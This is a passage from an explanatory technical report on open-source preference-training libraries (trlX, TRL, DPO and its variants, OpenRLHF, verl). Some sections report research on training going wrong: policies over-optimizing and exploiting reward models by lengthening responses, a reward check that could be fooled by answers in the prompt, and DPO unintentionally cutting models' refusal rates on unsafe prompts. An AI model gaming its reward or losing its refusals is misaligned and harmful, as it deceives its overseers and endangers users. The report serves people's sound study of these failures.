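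CarperAI does not seem to have announced that trlX was ending or given a reason, but people did leave. CarperAI had joined Stability AI, the company known for its image generators, and Castricato left in the summer of 2023 because he wanted to get back to engineering. CarperAI's newest dataset on Hugging Face dates from that July. Five contributors had made 195 of trlX's 337 commits, so losing a few people could easily have stopped development. This is an inference, but it explains the timing better than any purely technical cause.

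trlX's design probably made things worse. It was meant for companies with perhaps a thousand GPUs and their own engineers. Castricato says the number of people starring the repository "exploded" after ChatGPT came out, but many of the newcomers were bloggers and hobbyists. He recalls users asking for help with a 400-million-parameter model while he was busy with one a hundred times larger.

For large-scale PPO, trlX used one piece of software to generate rollouts and another to train the policy, so it had to copy new parameters from one to the other after each update. Castricato doesn't think the team ever found an efficient way to do this.

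Having two backends also meant doing some of the work twice. trlX added NeMo support for ILQL in version 0.5.0, but for PPO only in 0.7.0, the final release. trlX's release notes never mention DPO, which would have suited the hobbyists. TRL added a DPO trainer in its *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer* release.

Version limits on its dependencies may also have made trlX harder to maintain. One change in trlX 0.7.0 capped Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library, at version 4.27.1, and a later change in the same release upgraded the dependencies. Maintainers have to keep making such upgrades, or the library will eventually fail to load new models.

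trlX was not the only library of its generation to fade from view. In 2023, Havrilla and colleagues compared it with TRL, DeepSpeed-Chat and RL4LMs, from the Allen Institute for AI. AllenAI's *RL4LMs* reports more than 2,000 experiments on seven language tasks, so its developers had tested it thoroughly, but the repository has only 81 commits. When Hugging Face compared nine post-training libraries in March 2026, TRL was the only one of the four still on the list. Hugging Face chose the list, so this shows which libraries it saw as current alternatives, not that developers had abandoned the others.

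### Hugging Face's explanation for TRL

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) attributes TRL's survival to its design. By then TRL had more than 75 post-training methods, and each change of method had upset assumptions about what belonged in the core code. PPO needed a reward model, DPO did not, and reasoning training brought rewards back, often as simple programs that check answers. *TRL v1.0* argues that a library built around the original reward model would have become obsolete twice.

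They handle this by keeping stable and experimental code in one package. The stable part follows semantic versioning, a convention in which changes that could break users' code require a new first number, such as 2.0. In March 2026 it covered supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling, DPO, GRPO and RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. It did not include PPO, the method TRL began with. Hugging Face's *TRL* page on the Python package index warns that anything in the experimental part may change or disappear in any release without notice.

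Methods move into the stable part if enough people use them to justify the work of maintaining them. This is sensible for a small team, but it could keep out safety checks that few people turn on, even if those checks would matter a great deal in the rare run that goes wrong.

Hugging Face adopted the stability promise after other projects already depended on TRL. Unsloth and Axolotl, two fine-tuning tools with thousands of users between them, call TRL's code directly, so renaming an option or changing a default could break them. A default that weakens the KL penalty would reach these tools too, but people might be less likely to notice because the programs would still run.

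The maintainers also avoid sharing code between methods unless they have to. DPO and KTO (which learns from separate good and bad examples) could both inherit from a common "offline trainer". TRL instead gives each its own trainer, so a developer can change one without affecting the other. The GRPO and RLOO trainers contain long passages that match almost line for line. But anyone who fixes a mistake in one copy has to remember to fix it in the others. Hugging Face says this is manageable as long as the copies stay nearly identical.

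TRL's maintainers give Judge, a common interface for different ways of evaluating a model's output, as an example of an abstraction that failed. It seemed reasonable, but hardly anyone used it because it did not match how people ran evaluations. The maintainers now think they should have released the individual evaluators without the common interface. trlX had a similar problem with its "orchestrator", a class that managed rollouts separately from PPO updates, and its developers removed it from the public interface in version 0.5.0.

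TRL has kept changing quickly since version 1.0 and reached 1.12.0 by August 2026. Version 1.11.0 made its distillation trainer stable. This trainer teaches a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token, using text the student generates. KTO, still a candidate for promotion in March, had also joined the main package by then.

### Design or sponsorship?

Hugging Face's maintainers compiled these figures for the March 2026 announcement. The last two columns count back from 31 March.

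| Library | Downloads per month | GitHub stars | Last release | Last commit |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 | same day | 1 day |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | 11 months | 1 week |
| verl | 101,600 | 20,200 | 1 week | same day |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | 3 months | 1 day |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | 1 day | 1 day |

The download counts are a poor measure of the number of users. They include repeated installations by automated systems and exclude installations from source code, the method given in trlX's README. LLaMA-Factory has almost four times as many stars as TRL but less than 1% as many downloads, and it uses TRL for some of its training methods.

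A simpler explanation for TRL's survival is that Hugging Face pays people to maintain it. The company also develops Transformers, so TRL's maintainers can more easily prepare for changes that would surprise outside developers. TRL's history supports this explanation. It was small and simple in 2021, yet it still fell into neglect, and it recovered after Hugging Face staff took it up. One of them, Younes Belkada, wrote 14 of the 33 early pull requests in a sample on Ecosyste.ms. The design rules cannot explain that recovery, since the maintainers say they developed the design over years of use.

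Money and a popular ecosystem are not enough to keep a library active, though. trlX stalled even though it had Stability AI's backing and worked closely with Hugging Face's libraries. torchtune came from Meta's PyTorch team and had the second-highest download count of the nine libraries, but it had gone 11 months without a release. OpenRLHF and verl have stayed active without Hugging Face's sponsorship.

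Sponsorship better explains why TRL survived its early years, because it put people back to work on a neglected library. The design probably mattered more later, when those people had to add dozens of methods without breaking other projects. The evidence for the design's role is weaker, because it comes mostly from the maintainers, and nobody has compared TRL with an equally well-staffed library that has a more rigid design.

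## What did direct preference optimization remove from the code?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model and without generating any text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) kept the goal of OpenAI's 2019 code, a high reward without too much drift from the reference model, and showed that a policy can be trained toward that goal directly from human choices. trlX's ILQL had already avoided the reward model and the rollouts, but it added two new kinds of output to the model, while DPO adds none.

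### Deriving the loss

The derivation begins with the best possible policy under the KL penalty. For a prompt $x$, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the average penalized reward of any policy $\pi$ becomes

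$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. This is the formula from Ziegler and colleagues, with the constant written out.

The constant is the difficulty, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ responses of 20 tokens. DPO avoids the sum by solving for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

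$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ leaves the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\rho(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\rho(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

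Direct preference optimization uses the reward model's loss but replaces the score with $\beta$ times a log-ratio. Training becomes a classification problem in which the policy predicts which of two responses a person chose.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, and 37% as likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response is 57%, and the loss is 0.55. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69.

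Each update pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The strength of the push is $\beta$ times the probability that the policy assigns to the wrong ranking of the pair, here 0.1 × 0.43. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

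### What went and what stayed

Once the code has each response's log-probability under both models, the loss takes three lines:

```python
policy_gap = policy_chosen - policy_rejected
reference_gap = reference_chosen - reference_rejected
loss = -logsigmoid(beta * (policy_gap - reference_gap))
```

RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* gives almost the same code, and the core of TRL's version is not much longer. A walk-through by dongwang218 in *Overview of RL for LLMs* reduces the whole trainer to one function that runs the policy and then the frozen reference model on both responses and compares the results.

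| Part | PPO code | DPO code |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Train the reward model | Train the policy |
| Reward model | Scores every rollout | None |
| Value model | Predicts reward at each token | None |
| Rollouts | The policy writes them throughout the run | None |
| Reference model | Supplies the KL penalty on rollouts | Supplies the log-ratios on the dataset |
| $\beta$ | Fixed, or adjusted by a controller | Fixed |

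The last row is a loss for anyone who valued OpenAI's adaptive controller. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that the derivation assumes a fixed $\beta$ and a fixed reference model. Researchers have tried changing $\beta$ for each batch or updating the reference model periodically. Lee and colleagues adjust $\beta$ for each pair, depending on whether a slightly different value would separate the two responses better. These methods are meant to improve benchmark results, not to keep the trained model at a chosen distance from the reference model.

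Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. For Reddit summaries, they used OpenAI's 2020 comparisons and a model that CarperAI had fine-tuned. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. The dialogue comparison was weaker because the only PPO model available came from trlX's examples, and the team could not get it to beat the base model.

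### The reference code and its spread

The original DPO code has four main files. Its README, *direct preference optimization*, describes two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, supervised fine-tuning took about an hour and a half on four A100 GPUs, and DPO took about two and three-quarter hours, or about 11 GPU-hours.

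After adding DPO to TRL, Hugging Face published the Alignment Handbook, a set of training recipes, and used TRL's trainer to make Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) added DPO to its open-instruct code and used it to train models with up to 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the largest model in the original DPO paper.

### Dropping the reference model too

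Two methods from 2024, ORPO and SimPO, removed the reference model as well. This saves memory and a pass through a second network, and removes what remained of the KL penalty.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines both training stages. It takes the ordinary loss for imitating the chosen response and adds a preference term,

$$-\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_c/(1-p_c)}{p_r/(1-p_r)}\right),$$

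where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the average probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. If $p_c$ is 0.5 and $p_r$ is 0.4, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the term is 0.51 times $\lambda$. The imitation loss keeps the policy close to the chosen text, which partly makes up for the missing reference model.

SimPO (simple preference optimization) has no imitation loss. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, writes it as

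$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Dividing by length addresses a known bias in DPO, which adds up log-ratios over all the tokens. As dongwang218 points out, a gain of 0.1 per token comes to 1 over 10 tokens and 10 over 100, so a long response can look much better than a short one.

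dongwang218 also warns that without a reference model the policy can collapse onto the winning responses, or make the losing ones unlikely by writing nonsense. Li's results suggest that this is a risk and not a certainty. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, SimPO was the worst of the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7% correct against DPO's 49.1%. At 7 billion it was the best, with 85.8% against 83.9%. The small-model result may owe something to the settings. With Li's $\beta$ of 0.1 and $\gamma$ of 0.5, SimPO meets its target only when the chosen response's tokens are about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's, on average.

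Li also ran 20 variants of the DPO loss five times each, and none beat the original by a statistically significant amount. These are math scores, so they don't show whether the reference model helps preserve a model's refusals or honesty.

### What developers can no longer check

Developers can test a reward model before they train a policy, and reuse it for the next one. DPO's nearest equivalent is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. A developer who keeps the reference model can calculate this reward for any response, but it changes with every update during training and does not provide an independent check on the policy.

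The implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs is also a poor guide to the policy's quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared this accuracy with how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. For DPO, they found little or no correlation, and the training loss was no better a guide.

DPO training doesn't generate text, so developers have no new text to read unless the code samples some separately. If someone swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the data, an error similar to OpenAI's sign-flip bug, the loss would fall as usual while the policy learned the opposite of what the labelers wanted. The reference code samples text at each evaluation by default, but its README recommends turning this off for the multi-GPU trainers because it is slow, and the README's complete example commands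 all do so.

A deeper problem with the fixed dataset is that the loss measures log-ratios only on responses in the dataset, while KL divergence depends on every response the policy might generate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss, through the reference model. That is true of the ideal solution, but not necessarily of a policy trained on a fixed dataset.

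Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a small example with three possible responses. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest when the policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives them 49.5% each has the same loss as one that gives them 0.5% each and the unjudged response 99%. DPO doesn't correct a bad response until someone adds it to the data. PPO would sample the third response, score it and penalize the policy for drifting from the reference model, so the response would affect training even if its score were wrong.

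### Over-optimization without a reward model

The original DPO paper left open whether a policy could over-optimize without a reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of $\beta$, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

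Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model, much as it had with PPO in OpenAI's 2020 experiments. When the constraint was loose, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately. IPO, which targets a fixed margin and so puts less pressure on the model to keep widening the gap, deteriorated less than the other two.

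Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, so the policies were not just exploiting a preference for long summaries. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop training, because the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy don't reliably show when to do so. Someone has to generate text and judge it, which is work that DPO removed from the training loop.

### Chosen responses that lose probability

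DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. A pair with log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one has the same margin, and so the same loss, as the worked pair with +2 and −1. But the policy is only 37% as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response, and the lost probability must go to responses outside the pair.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They first produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" had a worse result, because the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

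The same thing happened in an attempt to make chat models safer. For each unsafe prompt, the model generated two responses, and an automated judge marked each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and another model broke ties. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. On those prompts, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, and lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of similar ones. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

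Razin and colleagues can predict which pairs will cause trouble. They add up the model's internal vectors along each response, giving $H_c$ for the chosen one and $H_r$ for the rejected one, and calculate

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2.$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate. Adding an imitation loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Human-labeled pairs with responses from many different models caused no displacement.

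Razin and colleagues say that it is often harmless for the chosen responses to lose probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues argue that this is expected, because developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so almost any later change makes those responses less likely on average. In their runs, summaries improved while the probability fell and got worse only past a certain point. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the fall occurs on test data as well as on the training pairs.

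According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO, to a close approximation, makes a response more likely if it wins comparisons more often than the policy's implicit reward predicts, and less likely if it wins less often. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons will lose probability if the implicit reward predicts 75%. That can be a reasonable correction, but the danger depends on which response gains probability. When a refusal loses probability, the response that gains it may be a harmful answer.

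### Putting the rollouts back

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but collects new pairs during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the current policy writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the code applies the DPO loss to the best and worst responses as a pair. The code therefore needs rollouts and a reward model again, and omits only the value model.

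Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the benefit of this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with a program checking the answers, and separately on ordinary user requests with a reward model scoring the responses. Offline DPO used only responses from the original model. In the semi-online version below, they updated the response-writing copy of the model every 10 training steps. GRPO scores each response against others for the same prompt.

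| Training | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % wins (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Fresh responses clearly helped, and the choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered much less. On math, the copy of the model that writes responses could be updated only every 100 steps and still match fully online training. Chosen responses also lost little probability in the math runs.

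Using a reward model again brought back the old problems. Responses to user requests grew longer because the reward model scored longer ones higher, so the team had to correct for length when choosing which version of the model to keep. Training only on user requests also lowered the Math500 score to 35.0%. On math, runs that kept the original reference model were more likely to collapse into very short answers. Updating the reference model made runs more stable but removed any fixed limit on total drift. Raising Adam's $\varepsilon$, the optimizer constant that had caused trouble in the reproduction of OpenAI's code, also prevented some collapses.

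Online DPO does not always beat offline DPO. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B's average on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while online DPO changed it by at most 0.2 points, which the paper attributes to the policy exploiting an external reward model. Both effects are small and come from one model, so this mainly shows that online DPO depends on a good scorer. Fresh samples would not necessarily prevent the loss of refusals, because the pairs that caused it in Razin and colleagues' work were also the model's own responses. A fairly safe model will keep producing pairs of similar refusals, which someone would have to filter out.

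Developers still use both offline and online DPO. The *Apertus 1.5* (2026) team, whose open model has a 70-billion-parameter version, tested both, along with length-normalized DPO and ways of combining the offline and online methods.

### More people doing preference training

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues said that DPO "meaningfully reduces the barrier" to training on human preferences. Wolfe, in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, argues that it also lowers the barrier to alignment research. *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a letter in the deeplearning.ai newsletter, said the DPO paper deserved a standing ovation.

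The research on DPO's failures is good evidence for this claim. The over-optimization study covered 63 combinations of loss, model size and $\beta$. Li's roughly 240 runs, most of them DPO or its variants, took about 235 GPU-hours in total. That is about 3% of what OpenAI used for one PPO run in 2020, though Li's hardware was newer. Few academic groups could have repeated a run like OpenAI's dozens of times to find out where it went wrong.

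Training that takes few resources helps careless and malicious users as much as anyone else. The loss favors whichever response the data marks as chosen, so the same few lines of code can train a model to refuse unsafe requests or to comply with them.

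## How do OpenRLHF and verl run reinforcement learning on large models?

PPO, GRPO and online DPO all train on fresh rollouts, and generating them takes most of the time in a large run. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that generation took 80% of the training time when profiling PPO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. OpenRLHF's documentation still gives the 80% figure, but the figure seems to describe PPO without the library's faster generation software. With that software, generation took between 47% and 61% of the time in the same paper's benchmarks. Long chains of reasoning raise the share again, often to above 90%, according to a later paper also titled *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

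Generation is slow because a model produces one token at a time. For each token, the GPU reads the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Training can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, but it needs memory for gradients and the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters.

Training and generation therefore suit different arrangements of the same model. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Training might put one-eighth of the model on each GPU. Generation is faster with four copies of the model, each split across two GPUs and handling its own share of the prompts. Since every training step includes both jobs, the code must either keep a separate copy of the policy for each job or rearrange one copy twice per step. OpenRLHF began with separate copies, and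 verl rearranges one.

### One step through OpenRLHF

OpenRLHF, first released in 2023, combines three existing programs. Ray assigns work to the machines in a cluster, vLLM generates text, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed trains the models. For PPO with a 70-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues used 32 GPUs. Sixteen ran vLLM, with four copies of the policy on four GPUs each. The policy in training, the value model, the reward model and the reference model used four GPUs each.

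A training step goes as follows:

1. vLLM writes responses to a batch of prompts and records each token's log-probability. When one response finishes, another can take its place immediately, so short responses don't hold up the GPU.
2. The reward, reference and value models process the responses. They can work at the same time because they have separate GPUs.
3. The code subtracts the KL penalty and calculates the advantages.
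4. DeepSpeed updates the policy and the value model. It divides each model's parameters, gradients and optimizer data among several GPUs, which collect the pieces of a layer when they need them.
5. The training GPUs send the policy's new parameters to vLLM through NCCL, Nvidia's software for moving data between GPUs.

The 70-billion-parameter run took about 75 minutes for 1,024 prompts. Generation took 2,253 seconds, training 1,801, scoring and log-probabilities 323, and sending the new parameters 112. The second copy of the policy therefore added little time, but it used memory, and the GPUs holding the other models were idle during generation. OpenRLHF later added a mode in which all the models run in turn on the same GPUs, and the main PPO example in its documentation now uses it.

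Version 0.10 of the project, released in April 2026, can train models that take images as input as well as text. The project also has a newer alternative to DeepSpeed, called Molt, meant for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### The same step through verl

verl is the open-source version of HybridFlow, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance developed. Part of its design concerns how to coordinate hundreds of GPUs. With a single controller, one program issues every instruction. This makes an algorithm easy to write and change, but a large model involves so many operations that sending them all from one place is slow. With many controllers, each GPU runs its own program and exchanges data with the others directly. This is fast, but the code for each model then contains instructions for sending data to the other models, so changing the algorithm means editing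 all of them.

HybridFlow uses a single controller between models and many controllers inside each one. Sheng and colleagues write PPO in eight lines. This is a simplified version with the models renamed:

```python
batch = policy.generate_sequences(prompts)
batch = value.compute_values(batch)
batch = reference.compute_log_prob(batch)
batch = reward.compute_reward(batch)
batch = compute_advantages(batch)
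value.update(batch)
policy.update(batch)
```

Each model's line of code starts work on many GPUs. The controller decides what runs next, while the rollouts travel directly between groups of GPUs. A developer removes the value model by deleting its lines. Adding a separate model that scores harm, as in the Safe-RLHF algorithm, takes five more lines.

The other part of the design rearranges the policy between training and generation. Suppose four GPUs each hold a quarter of the model for training, and generation needs two copies, each split in half across two GPUs. The obvious arrangement puts the first copy on GPUs 1 and 2 and the second on GPUs 3 and 4. GPU 2 then needs the second half of the model for generation, but its training quarter is in the first half, so it has to store both.

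HybridFlow instead pairs GPU 1 with GPU 3, and GPU 2 with GPU 4:

| GPU | Quarter for training | Half for generation | Quarter it must fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First | Second |
| 2 | Second | First | First |
| 3 | Third | Second | Fourth |
| 4 | Fourth | Second | Third |

Each GPU's training quarter is now part of its generation half, so the GPU fetches only one more quarter and stores nothing twice. For a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, each GPU receives 3.5 GB, compared with 10.5 GB in the obvious arrangement, which first gathers the whole model on every GPU. Sheng and colleagues report that their method cut the time to switch between training and generation by 55% on average, and by up to 89% for 70-billion-parameter models.

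In HybridFlow's PPO tests, putting all the models on the same GPUs was fastest with 16 to 64 GPUs, but with a 13-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, OpenRLHF's original arrangement of separate GPUs for each model was fastest. HybridFlow includes a search program that estimates the speed of different arrangements and chooses one before training starts.

verl's documentation for version 0.9.1, current in November 2026, says the library can train models of up to 671 billion parameters on hundreds of GPUs. Users can choose between several programs for training and for generation.

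### Speed results from the developers

Each of these comparisons comes from the developers of the faster system.

| Measured by | System | Baseline | GPUs | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Sheng and colleagues, 2024 | HybridFlow | DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF 0.2.5 and NeMo-Aligner | 8–128 A100s | 1.53–20.57 times |
| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | OpenRLHF | DeepSpeed-Chat, tuned by the OpenRLHF team | 16–32 A800s | 1.82–2.5 times |
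| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | OpenRLHF 0.8.5 | verl 0.4.0 | 8 H200s | 1.22–1.68 times |

HybridFlow's largest speedup was over Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner, which did not save intermediate results between tokens during generation. On PPO, HybridFlow was on average 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF. Sheng and colleagues made every response the same length because some of the baselines might not handle mixed lengths efficiently. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the long delays that a few very long responses can cause in real training.

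The speedups over verl reported in the OpenRLHF paper don't match its timings. Hu and colleagues say each speedup is a geometric mean over four response lengths. The means recalculated from their table are 1.15, 1.18 and 1.39 times for the three model sizes, but the paper reports 1.22, 1.42 and 1.68. The 1.68 reported for the 14-billion-parameter model cannot be an average, because the largest speedup for that model is 1.56. OpenRLHF was still faster in all 12 comparisons, by 3% to 56%.

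The 2025 paper also reports that OpenRLHF was 3.1 times as fast as TRL on school math problems and 3.6 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat on PPO. The DeepSpeed-Chat time, 855.09 seconds, matches one in the 2024 paper, so the team probably reused the old measurement.

For researchers who want to modify the code, its length matters as well as its speed. Hu and colleagues counted 8,523 lines of core code in OpenRLHF, 19,071 in TRL and 32,325 in verl. Shorter code is easier to check, although line count is a poor measure of clarity.

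### From a reward model to a reward function

trlX already accepted any Python function in place of a reward model, and OpenRLHF and verl extended this idea to large clusters. Sheng and colleagues point out that a program that checks math answers, or an isolated environment for running code, can take the reward model's place without changes to the rest of the system.

In OpenRLHF, one setting tells the library where to get rewards. It can be the web address of a reward model running on another machine or the path to a Python file. A function that checks answers can be very short:

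```python
def reward_func(queries, prompts, labels):
    correct = [final_answer(q) == a for q, a in zip(queries, labels)]
    rewards = torch.tensor(correct).float()
    return {"rewards": rewards, "scores": rewards, "extra_logs": {}}
```

Here `labels` contains the right answers, and `final_answer` is a function the user writes to find the answer in a response. The library uses `rewards` for training, can use `scores` to filter prompts, and records anything in `extra_logs`. Each entry in `queries` contains both the prompt and the response, so a check that searches the whole text for the right number might find it in the prompt.

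The documentation's example ignores the responses and assigns 0 or 1 at random. The example is only a template, but the training code would run with it.

For tasks that a single function call can't handle, such as using tools or fixing code after a failed test, OpenRLHF has users write an environment with two methods. `reset` sets up the task and returns the first observation. `step` takes the model's latest output and returns a reward, some feedback and a flag for whether the task is over. If the task isn't over, the library adds the feedback to the text and the policy continues. A coding environment might run the tests and return a reward of 1 if they pass, or a reward of 0 and the error message if they fail.

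*Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* (Griggs and Moritz, 2025) describes the same change across ten libraries. Early libraries had no explicit environment and just scored each output, while later ones added interfaces with `reset` and `step`, often running the environment in a separate container or on another machine. This separation matters when the policy writes code that the environment will execute. It also means the reward can depend on software outside the training library, so others can repeat a run only if that software is saved along with the training settings.

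### Generating and training at the same time

Long rollouts cause a problem that a faster generation program can't fully solve. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) works through a batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each, or 512 rollouts. At 32,000 tokens per rollout, that is about 16 million tokens. An H100 GPU running a 32-billion-parameter model generates about 1,200 tokens per second, so the batch takes

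$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{1{,}200} \approx 13{,}300 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 3.7 hours. Eight GPUs would need about 28 minutes, and until they finish, any GPUs reserved for training have nothing to do. One very long response can delay the whole batch, as can a slow tool or website in an environment.

Asynchronous training avoids the wait by running generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. The generating GPUs put finished rollouts into a buffer. The training GPUs take rollouts from it, update the policy and periodically send back new parameters. OpenRLHF has offered this as an option since version 0.8.0, released in May 2025. verl's fully asynchronous version was still in its experimental folder in late 2026, though its developers plan to move it into the main library.

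Hugging Face surveyed 16 open-source libraries in March 2026 while planning an asynchronous trainer for TRL, whose GRPO trainer still alternated between generation and training. Eight of the 16, including verl, used Ray to coordinate their parts. Hugging Face wrote that all 16 had independently arrived at separate GPUs for generation and training. That overstates the agreement, because it chose libraries for their asynchronous designs, and its own tables list one, ART, as synchronous. The survey left out OpenRLHF, which also uses Ray. When a reader asked why, one of the survey's writers said the list was only a first pass.

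The cost of asynchronous training is that rollouts can become stale: by the time the trainer uses a response, the policy may have changed several times. Libraries deal with this in three main ways, often in combination:

- They label each rollout with the version of the policy that wrote it and discard those that are too old, which wastes the work of generating them.
- They limit the size of the buffer, so that rollouts can't wait there for long.
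- They keep old rollouts but give each token a weight, the probability of the token under the newer policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. This is importance sampling.

If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the new one gives it 0.30, its weight is 1.5. Libraries usually cap the weights so that a few very large ones don't dominate an update.

Some rollouts come from more than one version of the policy. When new parameters arrive partway through a response, verl's asynchronous mode saves the unfinished text and its log-probabilities, loads the parameters and continues. Another library, PipelineRL, changes the parameters between one token and the next without stopping. Because tokens in the same response may come from different versions, the code needs to keep the probability recorded when each token was generated.

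Another option is to change the algorithm. In September 2026 OpenRLHF added FlashREINFORCE, which needs only one rollout per prompt, so a finished rollout never has to wait for others from the same prompt.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Rollouts can fail to match the policy being trained even when they are generated with its current parameters. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded the same parameters into vLLM and FSDP, PyTorch's system for training a model across GPUs, and compared the probabilities they gave to the same tokens. The differences could be large, with certain tokens given a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP.

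The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the two programs order their calculations differently. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny difference can change which experts a token goes to, which changes every later calculation.

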